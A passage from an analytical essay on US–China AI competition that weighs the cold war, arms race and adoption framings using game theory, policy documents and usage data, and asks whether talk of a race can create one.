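3. Each country therefore races, because it fears being left behind more than it fears the cost of racing.
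4. Secrecy and denial follow. Each country hides its best work and tries to keep the other from getting chips, minerals and models.
5. Each country enlists allies, because neither controls the whole AI supply chain.

If this is right, two governments that wanted only to be safe could still end up with a build-up, separate technology systems and rival blocs, which are three of the four marks of a cold war.

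Allison and Schmidt's version of the argument requires only that AI give an edge in battle, not a decisive strategic advantage. A fighter pilot has to observe, orient, decide and act, and the pilot who does this faster than the enemy usually wins. Allison and Schmidt expect AI to do it so much faster than people that armies will have to adopt it. Fearon's reply about nuclear deterrence does not rebut this version, because a country can fear losing a war over Taiwan or in the South China Sea without fearing conquest.

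Allison and Schmidt also explain why an AI race might not settle down as the nuclear one did. Once both superpowers could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, more warheads added little. Allison and Schmidt looked for a similar plateau in AI and could not find one. If nobody knows how much AI is enough, neither country has an obvious point at which to stop.

Verifying limits on AI is hard because the same data centre can train a customer-service chatbot one month and a hacking tool the next. Satellite images could be used to count Soviet missile silos, but they don't show what a computer is running. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* describes a rivalry in which each side guesses at the other's motives and arms for the worst case. When it was published, the American and Chinese leaders were barely speaking. Trump and Xi have since met repeatedly, but their summits don't let either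 side see inside the other's laboratories.

Ferguson illustrates the point about suspicion with Liu Cixin's Chinese science-fiction novel *The Dark Forest*, which he treats as a guide to how Xi's China thinks. Civilisations in the novel cannot tell whether others are peaceful, and a weak one may suddenly leap ahead in technology, so the safest policy is to destroy any that they find. One novel is poor evidence of how China thinks, even a popular and officially approved one, but its "chains of suspicion" describe the problem well. For suspicion to end, Beijing must be peaceful, Washington must believe that it is, and Beijing must believe that Washington believes it.

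There is some evidence that governments are racing. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The largest American companies spend many times more, but those who believe a cold war has begun would say that the government could use the companies' data centres in a crisis.

Efforts to deny rivals technology and build alliances are easier to document. The commission that proposed the Manhattan Project for AGI also asked for more staff to enforce export controls, a senior official to persuade other countries to join them, and a US-led coalition of "like-minded countries". In 2024, Amodei suggested that democracies form an "entente" to stay ahead in AI and limit their adversaries' access to chips. A critic in Current Affairs replied that the word recalls the alliances before 1914, which turned a local conflict into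 a world war.

The remaining mark of a cold war is rivalry between political systems. Allison and Schmidt think AI could rescue authoritarian government, which many Americans had expected to fail, by helping the Communist Party watch and manage 1.4 billion people. The Party could then promote its system to other countries as better than democracy. The historian Arthur Herman adds that the Soviet Union wanted to remake the world but lacked the science and the money, and that China has both. These are reasons to expect an ideological contest, but they don't establish that Beijing is asking other governments to copy its system, as Moscow did.

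People who hold this view cite several signs of a cold war in 2026. One is American accusations that Chinese companies copy US models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Others are the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and rival groups such as Pax Silica and WAICO. An opinion writer in The Jakarta Post concluded in October that the world was "drifting into" a new cold war, but noted that WAICO does not bind its members, which makes it a much looser bloc than the Warsaw Pact.

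### The race as a game

A simple game shows why two countries might race even if both would prefer not to. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and restraint without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are illustrative, with higher numbers being better and the American payoff listed first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
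| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better whatever China does, so it "dominates" restraint. The same is true for China, so both countries race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the harshest form of the security dilemma.

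Critics of the race dispute the payoff of 4 for racing alone, because a country gets it only if it can control the AI it builds, and a country that hurries may not be able to. If racing alone carries a 40% chance of losing control, and losing control is worth −2, then racing alone is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−2) = 1.6. That is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever the chance of losing control is above one in six.

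Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither country gains by abandoning it alone. But mutual racing is also stable, since a country that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If Washington thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to the United States and racing is worth 1.6*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 0.6*p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above about 42%.

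An out-of-control AI might also harm both countries, whichever one built it. If there is a 40% chance of this whenever either country races, mutual racing is worth −0.2 to each country, and holding back while the other races is worth −0.8. Each country would still race if it were sure that the other would, but it would now need to be only 30% confident that the other would hold back to do the same.

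Both governments have to believe in the danger for either to hold back. If Washington accepts the 40% figure but Beijing thinks the risk is zero, racing is still Beijing's best choice whatever Washington does. Washington can work this out, so it races too.

The two camps disagree about the danger and about trust. Trump rejects the danger, and said in September that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month over the risk of extinction, told reporters he hoped people in China would see the same problem and agree to slow down together, according to the Associated Press' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Ferguson's objection is about trust. In 2020 Schmidt and Allison proposed that the two countries compete and cooperate at once, as Apple and Samsung do, and Ferguson answered that the Communist Party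 "isn't Samsung".

Amodei accepts the danger but also worries about trust. He calls the rivalry with China the hardest dilemma for any attempt to limit the speed of AI, because an agreement would need very strict verification that might take years to build, as Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate* reports. Trust has been easier among American companies. When Amodei offered independent evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

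The game also treats the choice as a single decision, but the two countries choose again every year. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can last if each side can see a breach and respond before the other gains too much. Aschenbrenner would answer that the first country to reach superintelligence might leave its rival no time to respond.

### Electricity or weapon

In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), Horowitz made the strongest objection to this argument. He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. He expected many AI arms races involving many countries, rather than one between the United States and China. Others go further and deny that countries can have an arms race over a general-purpose technology at all. A Chinese hospital that uses AI to read scans does not make Americans less safe, and American companies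 can profit by selling to it.

The objection would change the payoffs. The dilemma assumes that a country left behind gets 0. If it could buy or copy most of the benefits of its rival's AI, it might get 2. It would then do better by holding back while its rival races than by racing too, which would get it only 1, so racing would no longer be the dominant strategy.

One reply is that AI has become a weapon too. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, wrote in the Financial Times, as quoted by NonZero Newsletter, that AI models are now "the decisive offensive and defensive tools in cyber space". The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December 2026 support his claim, since both companies found them with models they were developing for general use. A state cannot easily buy this advantage from a rival, because the rival would keep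 the most dangerous discoveries for itself.

Ferguson, Schmidt and the researcher Lisa Klaassen offer another reply in a Foreign Affairs essay, which Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarises. They argue that from the 1970s to about 2010, software was so cheap to copy that states had little reason to fight over it. Frontier AI improves with more computing power, so it depends on energy, minerals, advanced chips and large amounts of capital, all of which are scarce. They compare it to the silver that sustained Habsburg Spain and the oil behind twentieth-century American power, which states fought over even though neither was a weapon.

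These replies show that states can race for a general-purpose technology. McGuire's is the more convincing, but it applies better to cyber operations than to the economy, where a follower can still gain a lot by buying or copying. The comparison with oil is weaker evidence of a cold war, because countries that competed for oil also sold it to one another. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt themselves warn that empires more often exhaust themselves defending what they hold than fall to an outside enemy. New technology can also wipe out a leader's advantage. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made the rest of its own battleships obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up.

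## The case that the contest is over adoption

If AI is more like electricity than like a battleship, using it widely may matter more than inventing the best version. Some American scholars have built a rival to the cold war argument on this idea. They think AI has no finish line, and that power goes to the country that spreads it through its own factories, offices and hospitals, and into the systems that other countries rely on.

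Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, makes this case in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs. He thinks the United States and China are in several contests at once: to build the best models, to control chips and data centres, to get other countries to use their technology and standards, and to put AI into robots, vehicles and weapons. Kahl and Mitre's earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts at least five. Because leading in one contest does not guarantee leading in the others, Kahl thinks the most likely result is a lopsided split, in which American companies sell the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker but cheaper technology abroad and build AI into machines.

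This forecast depends on weaker models being good enough. Kahl believes they already are for drafting text, translating documents, writing routine code and answering customers, tasks on which he sees little difference between the best American and Chinese models. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Kahl thinks such sales make the split more likely.

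### How the United States overtook Britain

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and in an essay adapted from it, *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024). Ding thinks general-purpose technologies raise productivity only after many industries have adopted them. For these technologies, he rejects the view, found in many accounts of national power, that a country rises by inventing something new and dominating the industry that grows from it. Adoption takes people who know how to use the technology, so he expects a country with many competent engineers to gain more than one with a few brilliant inventors.

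His best example is the United States between about 1870 and 1914. The important advance was in machine tools, which let factories make interchangeable parts. The United States used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, although it did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery. State colleges and technical institutes trained many mechanical engineers. American industry also standardised screw threads and other components, so a part or a skill from one factory was useful in another. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones, and the United States had passed Britain in productivity.

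Ding makes a similar argument about Britain's rise a century earlier. Britain's rivals had better schools for expert scientists and engineers, but Britain had more places where ordinary workers could learn applied mechanics. A few industrial revolutions are a small sample, though, and rich countries can afford more schools and machines, so the training may be partly a result of growth.

In 2024 Ding thought the United States was better placed than China, because its businesses had been much quicker to adopt cloud computing, smart sensors and industrial software. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to such technologies, 67 places behind the United States. It had 29 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while the United States had 159. Ding calls the university figure a rough gauge, and it probably measures research strength better than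 the supply of ordinary engineers, which matters more in his theory. In a South China Morning Post interview republished as *China vs. USA* (2026), he described the contest as a "diffusion marathon" that would take decades.

Adopting AI may require fewer trained people than adopting machine tools did. An office worker can give a chatbot instructions in plain English, and AI agents can do some of the programming needed to connect a model to a company's records. If agents take over much of that work, a large pool of engineers will be less of an advantage than it was in 1907.

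### What China is trying to do

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many sectors at once, from manufacturing and health care to education and government services, and are not trying to reach AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Improving these sectors is the purpose of "AI Plus", the national programme for adoption. The State Council's August 2025 plan for the programme set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

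China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 has similar priorities. According to The Wire China, the Communist Party's Central Committee recommended in October 2025 that the plan put more AI into industry, culture, public health and social governance. The finished plan directs AI research towards physical uses and treats robots as a main driver of growth, according to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Robots and other machines that use AI are also a key target for a new $138 billion state fund, according to Chan.

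China's spending also suggests that it is not racing to AGI on the American scale. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend an average of about nine times that annual amount each in 2026.

But China may be concentrating on adoption because it has no better option. Chan himself says that limited chips and capital help explain its approach. A government that wanted superintelligence but lacked the chips would behave much like one that did not want it. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. The five-year plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around American controls, especially on semiconductors, and Chan compares China's chip programme to the Manhattan Project. Chips from that programme could be used to run hospital software or to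 train a frontier model.

There is therefore good evidence that Beijing's current policy puts adoption first, but only weak evidence of what Beijing would do if it had as much compute as the United States. The evidence also complicates the idea of an arms race. Chan's clearest example of China reacting to the United States is in chips. Like Hass, he thinks American controls sped up Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. He offers no comparable example of Beijing starting a national project to reach AGI first.

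### How widely each country uses AI

China's lead in installing industrial robots is growing. It installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59% of the world total, up from 54% a year earlier, according to the federation's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of those robots. That share matters for self-sufficiency but not for Ding's theory, because a foreign robot raises a factory's output just as well.

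China also has far more factory workers than other countries. It has 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, fewer than the United States, Germany (449) or South Korea (1,220), according to The Robot Report. The installation figures are good evidence that Chinese factories adopt automation quickly, but they don't measure how much AI those factories use, because many industrial robots only repeat programmed movements.

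Surveys of AI use don't show a clear Chinese lead either. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the think tank CSIS, compares several. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3% in the United States. That would still mean about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, because China's population is much larger. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found almost the same overall use in Greater China and North America, but 25% of Chinese respondents used AI regularly for work, against 15% of North Americans.

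The share of people using AI is the better guide to productivity per worker, the subject of Ding's theory. The total number of users matters more for a company that wants a large home market or a lot of user data. On Microsoft's figures, the United States has the higher share and China has more users.

### Chinese models abroad

China has a stronger claim to lead in the spread of open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 models from Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for about four-fifths of the Chinese figure. Qwen's lead grew later in the year. By its August report, Hugging Face had counted about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models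 and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated software tests can download the same small model repeatedly, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. But a company may download a model once and use it for thousands of employees. Lambert and Brand found the same trend in other data. By February 2026, 70% of new models that developers adapted from existing open models were based on Chinese ones.

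Some of those developers work in countries allied with the United States. A South Korean think tank studied 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. It found that 49.3% started from Chinese models, 35.9% from American ones and 14.9% from South Korean ones, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In 2023 the Chinese share was 1.2%.

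Governments have paid for some of this work. Rakuten released Japan's largest model in March 2026 with help from a national AI programme, and the model's files showed that the company had started from DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Both models help a country get AI in its own languages without paying for a frontier model.

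Chinese models also do well on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose. In the week of 5–11 October 2026, Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion of the service's 172 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and American models processed 19 trillion, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. These two figures don't account for nearly 40% of the traffic. OpenRouter also suits developers who compare prices, whereas many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

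American companies still get most of the money. In July 2026 Anthropic had 43.5% of the business market and OpenAI 39.7%, according to data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Only 6.1% of the businesses that paid for AI used the platforms that offer open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the information company Thomson Reuters built a model from Qwen to review documents, a job Anthropic's Claude had done. DeepSeek, one of the most widely used Chinese developers, had only about $71 million in revenue in the first seven months of 2026 and made a loss.

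Low prices don't fully explain the spread of Chinese models. RAND (2026) estimated that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones. It also found that price did not meaningfully explain which models people around the world used, because most people use free versions. Language support and diplomacy didn't explain it either. Price probably matters more to developers, who pay for each token. Developers in South Korea named low cost as an attraction.

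It is less clear how much power China gets from the spread of its open models. Users keep the copies they download, so China's main source of leverage is control over access to later versions, and Chinese authorities are drafting rules on how companies release open models. Lu and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think China could also gain influence over opinion, because a model's design can favour one country's worldview, even in small ways. That is possible, but users can adapt an open model, so this influence is less secure than control over a closed one.

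### What Washington is selling

In *The Other AI Race*, published by Carnegie on 21 July 2025, Lu and Winter-Levy argued that Washington had put too much of its effort into keeping technology from China. They said it had promoted American AI mainly in a few rich states, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and had mostly overlooked the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

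China had more to offer those countries than cheap models. Its cloud companies typically charged 20% to 40% less than American ones in Southeast Asia. Many governments wanted data centres on their own soil, and China's state banks lent money for them without demanding political reforms. Chinese lenders were also more willing than American ones to take the risk of financing them.

Two days after the Carnegie article, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It created a programme in which groups of companies propose complete AI packages for foreign buyers. Each package must include chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The government can help the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic support.

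The programme addresses part of Carnegie's criticism, but Lu and Winter-Levy recommended a more selective approach. They wanted Washington to concentrate on cloud services and models in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In return, those countries would make limited promises, such as protecting data centres and removing Chinese network equipment from sensitive systems. Large countries like these tend to deal with both powers. Lu and Winter-Levy warned that if Washington refused to accept any Chinese technology, it might have to settle for small partners such as Costa Rica and Uruguay.

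A complete American package is harder to sell to a country that wants an American cloud and a Chinese model. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models made the sale harder still. It gave governments a reason to keep a downloaded Chinese model in reserve, even if they prefer the American one.

Chan proposes that Washington offer open models as well. American companies make more money from closed models, so he suggests that the government consider paying them, or giving them other incentives, to develop strong open ones too.

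### If AI speeds up AI research

The adoption argument is weakest if AI can greatly speed up AI research. The leader's models would then improve so quickly that a country using older models everywhere might still fall behind. Chan concedes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if the contest depended only on compute and a race to AGI.

A rough calculation shows that the value of wider adoption depends on how fast AI capability improves. Suppose a country's gain from AI equals the capability of its models multiplied by the share of its work that uses them. Suppose also that China uses AI in 40% of its work and the United States in 20%, but American models are six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the United States gets 28 units of benefit to China's 40. If it doubles every six months, the two countries are level, and if it doubles every three months, the United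 States gets 80 units to China's 40. If Microsoft's figures are right, China is a long way from using AI in twice as much of its work as the United States does.

Supporters of the adoption view can reply that benefits don't rise in proportion to capability. A model that already answers nearly all of a bank's routine questions correctly can't become four times better at the job. Ramp's data on business spending fit this argument. Fable 5, which many considered the most advanced model available in the summer of 2026, accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Most of their work evidently didn't justify paying for the best model.

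Electricity and manufacturing capacity matter as well. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, rejects the idea that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first, and sees "no race with a clear end point". He wants the United States to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing and help companies use AI. If it doesn't, he thinks China might do better once computing power is no longer the main constraint. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan.

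The reply works well for banks and factories, but less well where rivals compete directly, as in code-breaking. Using a weaker model in every office does not make up for missing a flaw that a rival has found. Speed is also a problem for Ding's historical comparison. American industry had about 40 years to train engineers and put machine tools to work. If AI research accelerated sharply, the leader could gain a large advantage in a few years, before a slower country could spread its own AI through its economy.

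## The case against the words cold war and race

Some scholars accept that the United States and China are rivals in AI but raise two independent objections to the words people use for the rivalry. Historians and China specialists think "cold war" is a poor comparison. Other researchers think the story of an "AI race" is partly untrue and could help start a real one.

### The Soviet comparison

Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University who worked on China policy at the State Department from 2006 to 2008, made the historical argument in *There Will Not Be a New Cold War* (March 2021). He accepts that the US and China are in a dangerous military competition, but thinks their rivalry lacks three things that made the US–Soviet one so violent: separate economic blocs, opposing alliances and a worldwide struggle between ideologies. Together, these could turn a local war into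 a contest between nuclear powers, as in Korea and Vietnam.

The difference is clearest in trade. In 1979, one of their better years for trade, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged about $4.5 billion of goods, or roughly $20 billion in today's money, most of it American farm produce. In 2025 the American trade deficit with China was about $200 billion, according to *Trump, Xi, and the Specter of 1914* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), by the Yale historian Odd Arne Westad. Total trade was larger still, because a deficit is only the gap between what Americans bought and what they sold.

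The trend is less favorable to Christensen's argument, because the deficit has fallen from more than $400 billion in 2018. Some of the trade no longer appears in the figures because tariffs have rerouted it, and Chinese parts now reach American shops through factories in Vietnam and Mexico. Even so, the two economies are less entangled than when he wrote.

Christensen points out that Washington tried to cripple the Soviet economy, whereas American markets, investment and universities did more for China's growth after 1978 than any other outside help.

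The alliances are also lopsided. The United States has more than 60 allies and security partners, while China has one formal ally, North Korea, and a close partnership with Pakistan. Christensen could not imagine Russian troops fighting over Taiwan, and noted that Russia sells weapons to India and Vietnam, which both have territorial disputes with China. He also did not think America's allies would form a bloc against China, because China was the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Australia. He concluded that no country can create a cold war alone, even if its leaders talk like cold warriors.

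On ideology, Christensen relies partly on Xi's words. In 2017 Xi told a Communist Party congress that China offered "a new option" to developing countries, which some Americans took as a plan to export the Chinese system. Soon afterwards he told foreign political parties that China would not ask other countries to copy it. Xi had an obvious reason to reassure them, so China's actions are better evidence. It sells surveillance cameras to both democracies and dictatorships, and its influence campaigns abroad mostly try to silence criticism of the Party. It also teaches governance to officials from countries such as Cambodia and Sudan, which Christensen considers the closest it comes to promoting its system. The Soviet Union went much further by supporting communist parties that wanted to overthrow their governments.

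AI shows one hint of an ideological contest. A commentary by the editorial board of the Beijing Cultural Review, translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, contrasts American AI, driven by "runaway tech capital", with a "human-centered" path that it credits to DeepSeek. But the board is not the Chinese government, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models without accepting the commentary's politics.

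### What Beijing gains by rejecting the phrase

Chinese officials have accused Washington of a "cold war mentality" for decades. Christensen observes that they usually do so when the United States strengthens its own or its allies' forces in Asia. He thinks the charge has mostly been false, although he agrees with Beijing that no new cold war exists.

The accusation blames the United States for the tension and appeals to countries that trade with both powers. Yang Jiemian, a Chinese scholar whose brother was China's top diplomat at the time, argued that a cold war would cost America's allies too much. An ally that believes Washington is starting one has a reason to stay out of US chip restrictions. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that Beijing avoids cold war language in public "even as it prepares urgently for a Cold War". Beijing's public language is therefore poor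 evidence of how it sees the rivalry.

### 1914 instead of 1947

The rivalry can be dangerous even if the Soviet comparison is wrong. The Cold War historian Arne Westad thinks today's world looks more like the years before 1914. In the Stimson Center interview *Arne Westad* (2026), he says this is because there are several great powers, they all trade within one market economy, and ideology does not determine most of what they do.

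In this comparison the United States resembles Britain, a leading power that feels it no longer gets enough out of the system it built. China resembles imperial Germany, which industrialised within a generation with the help of subsidies and state-run industrial espionage. China's share of world manufacturing is 28%, compared with Germany's 15% in 1913. Germany and China also tied themselves to declining neighbours, Austria-Hungary and Russia respectively, and Westad thinks Germany's alliance dragged it into war.

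American export controls look different when China is compared with Germany before 1914. Under the Cold War analogy, they resemble the containment that Washington kept up for four decades without a direct war. Westad fears they will convince ordinary Chinese people that the United States wants to stop their economy from growing, as Germans believed of their rivals before 1914. Some of China's elite also think the country may be at the peak of its relative power. A similar belief about Germany helped persuade its leaders to risk war sooner rather than later.

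The analogy with 1914 has weaknesses, especially for AI. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute, so the field has two great powers rather than several. *No New Cold War* (Christensen 2020) discusses the Norwegian scholar Øystein Tunsjø, who makes a similar point about power in general. He thinks today's world resembles the Cold War because China is far stronger than any country below it, as the Soviet Union was. Also, no government in 1914 had to fear that its cities would be destroyed within an hour. Westad's interviewer, Peter Slezkine, added that the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and South Asia had stayed separate. Westad replied that Europeans thought the same about the Balkan Wars.

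Zheng Wang, a professor of diplomacy at Seton Hall University, is more hopeful. In *The G-2 Reality* (2026), written after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he argues that each country can now hurt the other but cannot force the other to submit. In the western Pacific, China can make it very dangerous for American forces to intervene, but it cannot drive them out. In trade and technology, Washington can slow China's access to chips and Beijing can restrict rare earths, but each restriction pushes the other to find substitutes. Wang expects a tense coexistence, which the two governments call "strategic stability".

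Wang's argument fits AI models better than chips. DeepSeek's success shows that the United States cannot keep China out of the top group of model developers. But Chinese chipmakers are still far behind Nvidia, so China has not escaped the chip restrictions. Each country has leverage over the other, as Wang says, but that leverage is not equal in every part of the supply chain.

### What has changed since 2021

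Christensen said two developments would change his mind: a deliberate Chinese campaign to strengthen authoritarianism and undermine democracies around the world, and China replacing foreign suppliers with its own and relying less on global markets.

The evidence for a campaign against democracy is still thin, but China has moved towards self-reliance, especially in chips since the American controls of October 2022. Later events have also weakened some of Christensen's other evidence. He cited the investment agreement that the EU and China concluded in December 2020 as a sign that Europe was not joining a cold war, but the European Parliament froze the agreement two months after his essay appeared. He expected allies to resist wider restrictions on trade with China, but in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan limited exports of chip-making equipment.

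The military rivalry has sharpened too. Wang cites a study by the political scientists Nicholas Anderson and Daryl Press, who found that in a war over Taiwan, China could strike the bases American aircraft would have to fly from.

Christensen denies a general cold war but leaves room for one in technology. He wrote that in AI and 5G phone networks, competition "very well might look like a zero-sum, U.S.-Chinese cold war" for a long time. He added that even over 5G, Washington had struggled to persuade Britain and Germany to exclude the Chinese company Huawei.

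Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Brands and Gaddis, in *The New Cold War*, say a new cold war is beginning if the phrase means a long international rivalry, but not if it means the particular struggle that ended in 1991. Almost any lasting competition between great powers fits the first definition, including Britain's with Germany before 1914, which ended in a world war. A government can then learn very little from the phrase about what to expect. The critics of the Soviet comparison are still mostly right, though, about trade, alliances and ideology.

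### How talk of a race can cause one

Christensen doubts that Washington could start a cold war by declaring one, because a cold war needs many countries to take part. An arms race needs only two, and it could start because one government wrongly believes that the other is already racing.

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the story of a race, as well as a race itself, could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that makes the same argument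 and adds that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

The American companies that promoted the story often gained from it. Transformer, in an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives several cases:

- In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
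- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".

The claim that America and China are in an AI race may be true even if companies profit from it. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter chip controls so that China would fall behind, while Nvidia said that America would win by selling its technology everywhere. Joe Biden's administration used the race to justify export controls, and Trump's used it to justify less regulation. This suggests that some people had already settled on a policy and then found the race a convenient reason for it.

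The evidence about China matters more than the motives of American companies. China's five-year plan mentions exploring "development paths" for general AI, but the government has not gathered the country's scarce computing power into one project, as a state-led effort to reach AGI would require. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence "at any rate in public". They also find the American record inconsistent, since a government determined to win would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. If they are right, neither government had fully committed to a race for superintelligence by October 2026.

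Talk of a race could change that by strengthening the people in each country who want one. In July 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy who attended the conference, recalled a Chinese participant saying that the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. One remark is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, because a Chinese official who proposes slowing down must explain why China should do so while the United States says it intends to dominate.

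In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By autumn 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

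### Four readings of DeepSeek

The fear of a missile gap grew out of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recalls. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the phrase there within days and described the model as a wake-up call. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips.

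*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) summarises a study of four sets of texts from the months after the release: American government documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Liu and Widder looked at how each group linked physical things, such as chips, data centres and files of model weights, to a political story.

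The Nvidia H800 chip shows their method best. Nvidia designed it with reduced performance so that it could legally be sold in China, and DeepSeek trained its model on it. The four groups described the same chip very differently:

| Texts | What the chip stood for |
|---|---|
| US government | A choke point that leaks |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed |
| Reddit | Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu | China's continued dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's software |

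In a report, a US House committee accused Nvidia of skirting export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that the controls could hold back Chinese AI. Each government thus treated DeepSeek's model as proof that its own policy should go further, toward tighter controls in Washington and more self-reliance in Beijing.

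Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which officials use the idea of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the resulting chips, data centres and institutions as evidence of the race. They found the same pattern with computing power. DeepSeek's R1 performed well with far less of it than American companies were thought to need, which could have been a reason to build fewer data centres, but American officials argued for building them faster.

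Both official readings were doubtful. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that month that DeepSeek had bought most of its chips while they were still legal to sell, which weakens the claim of a leak. DeepSeek's chief executive had said the company's main obstacle was access to computing power, so the controls had not failed either.

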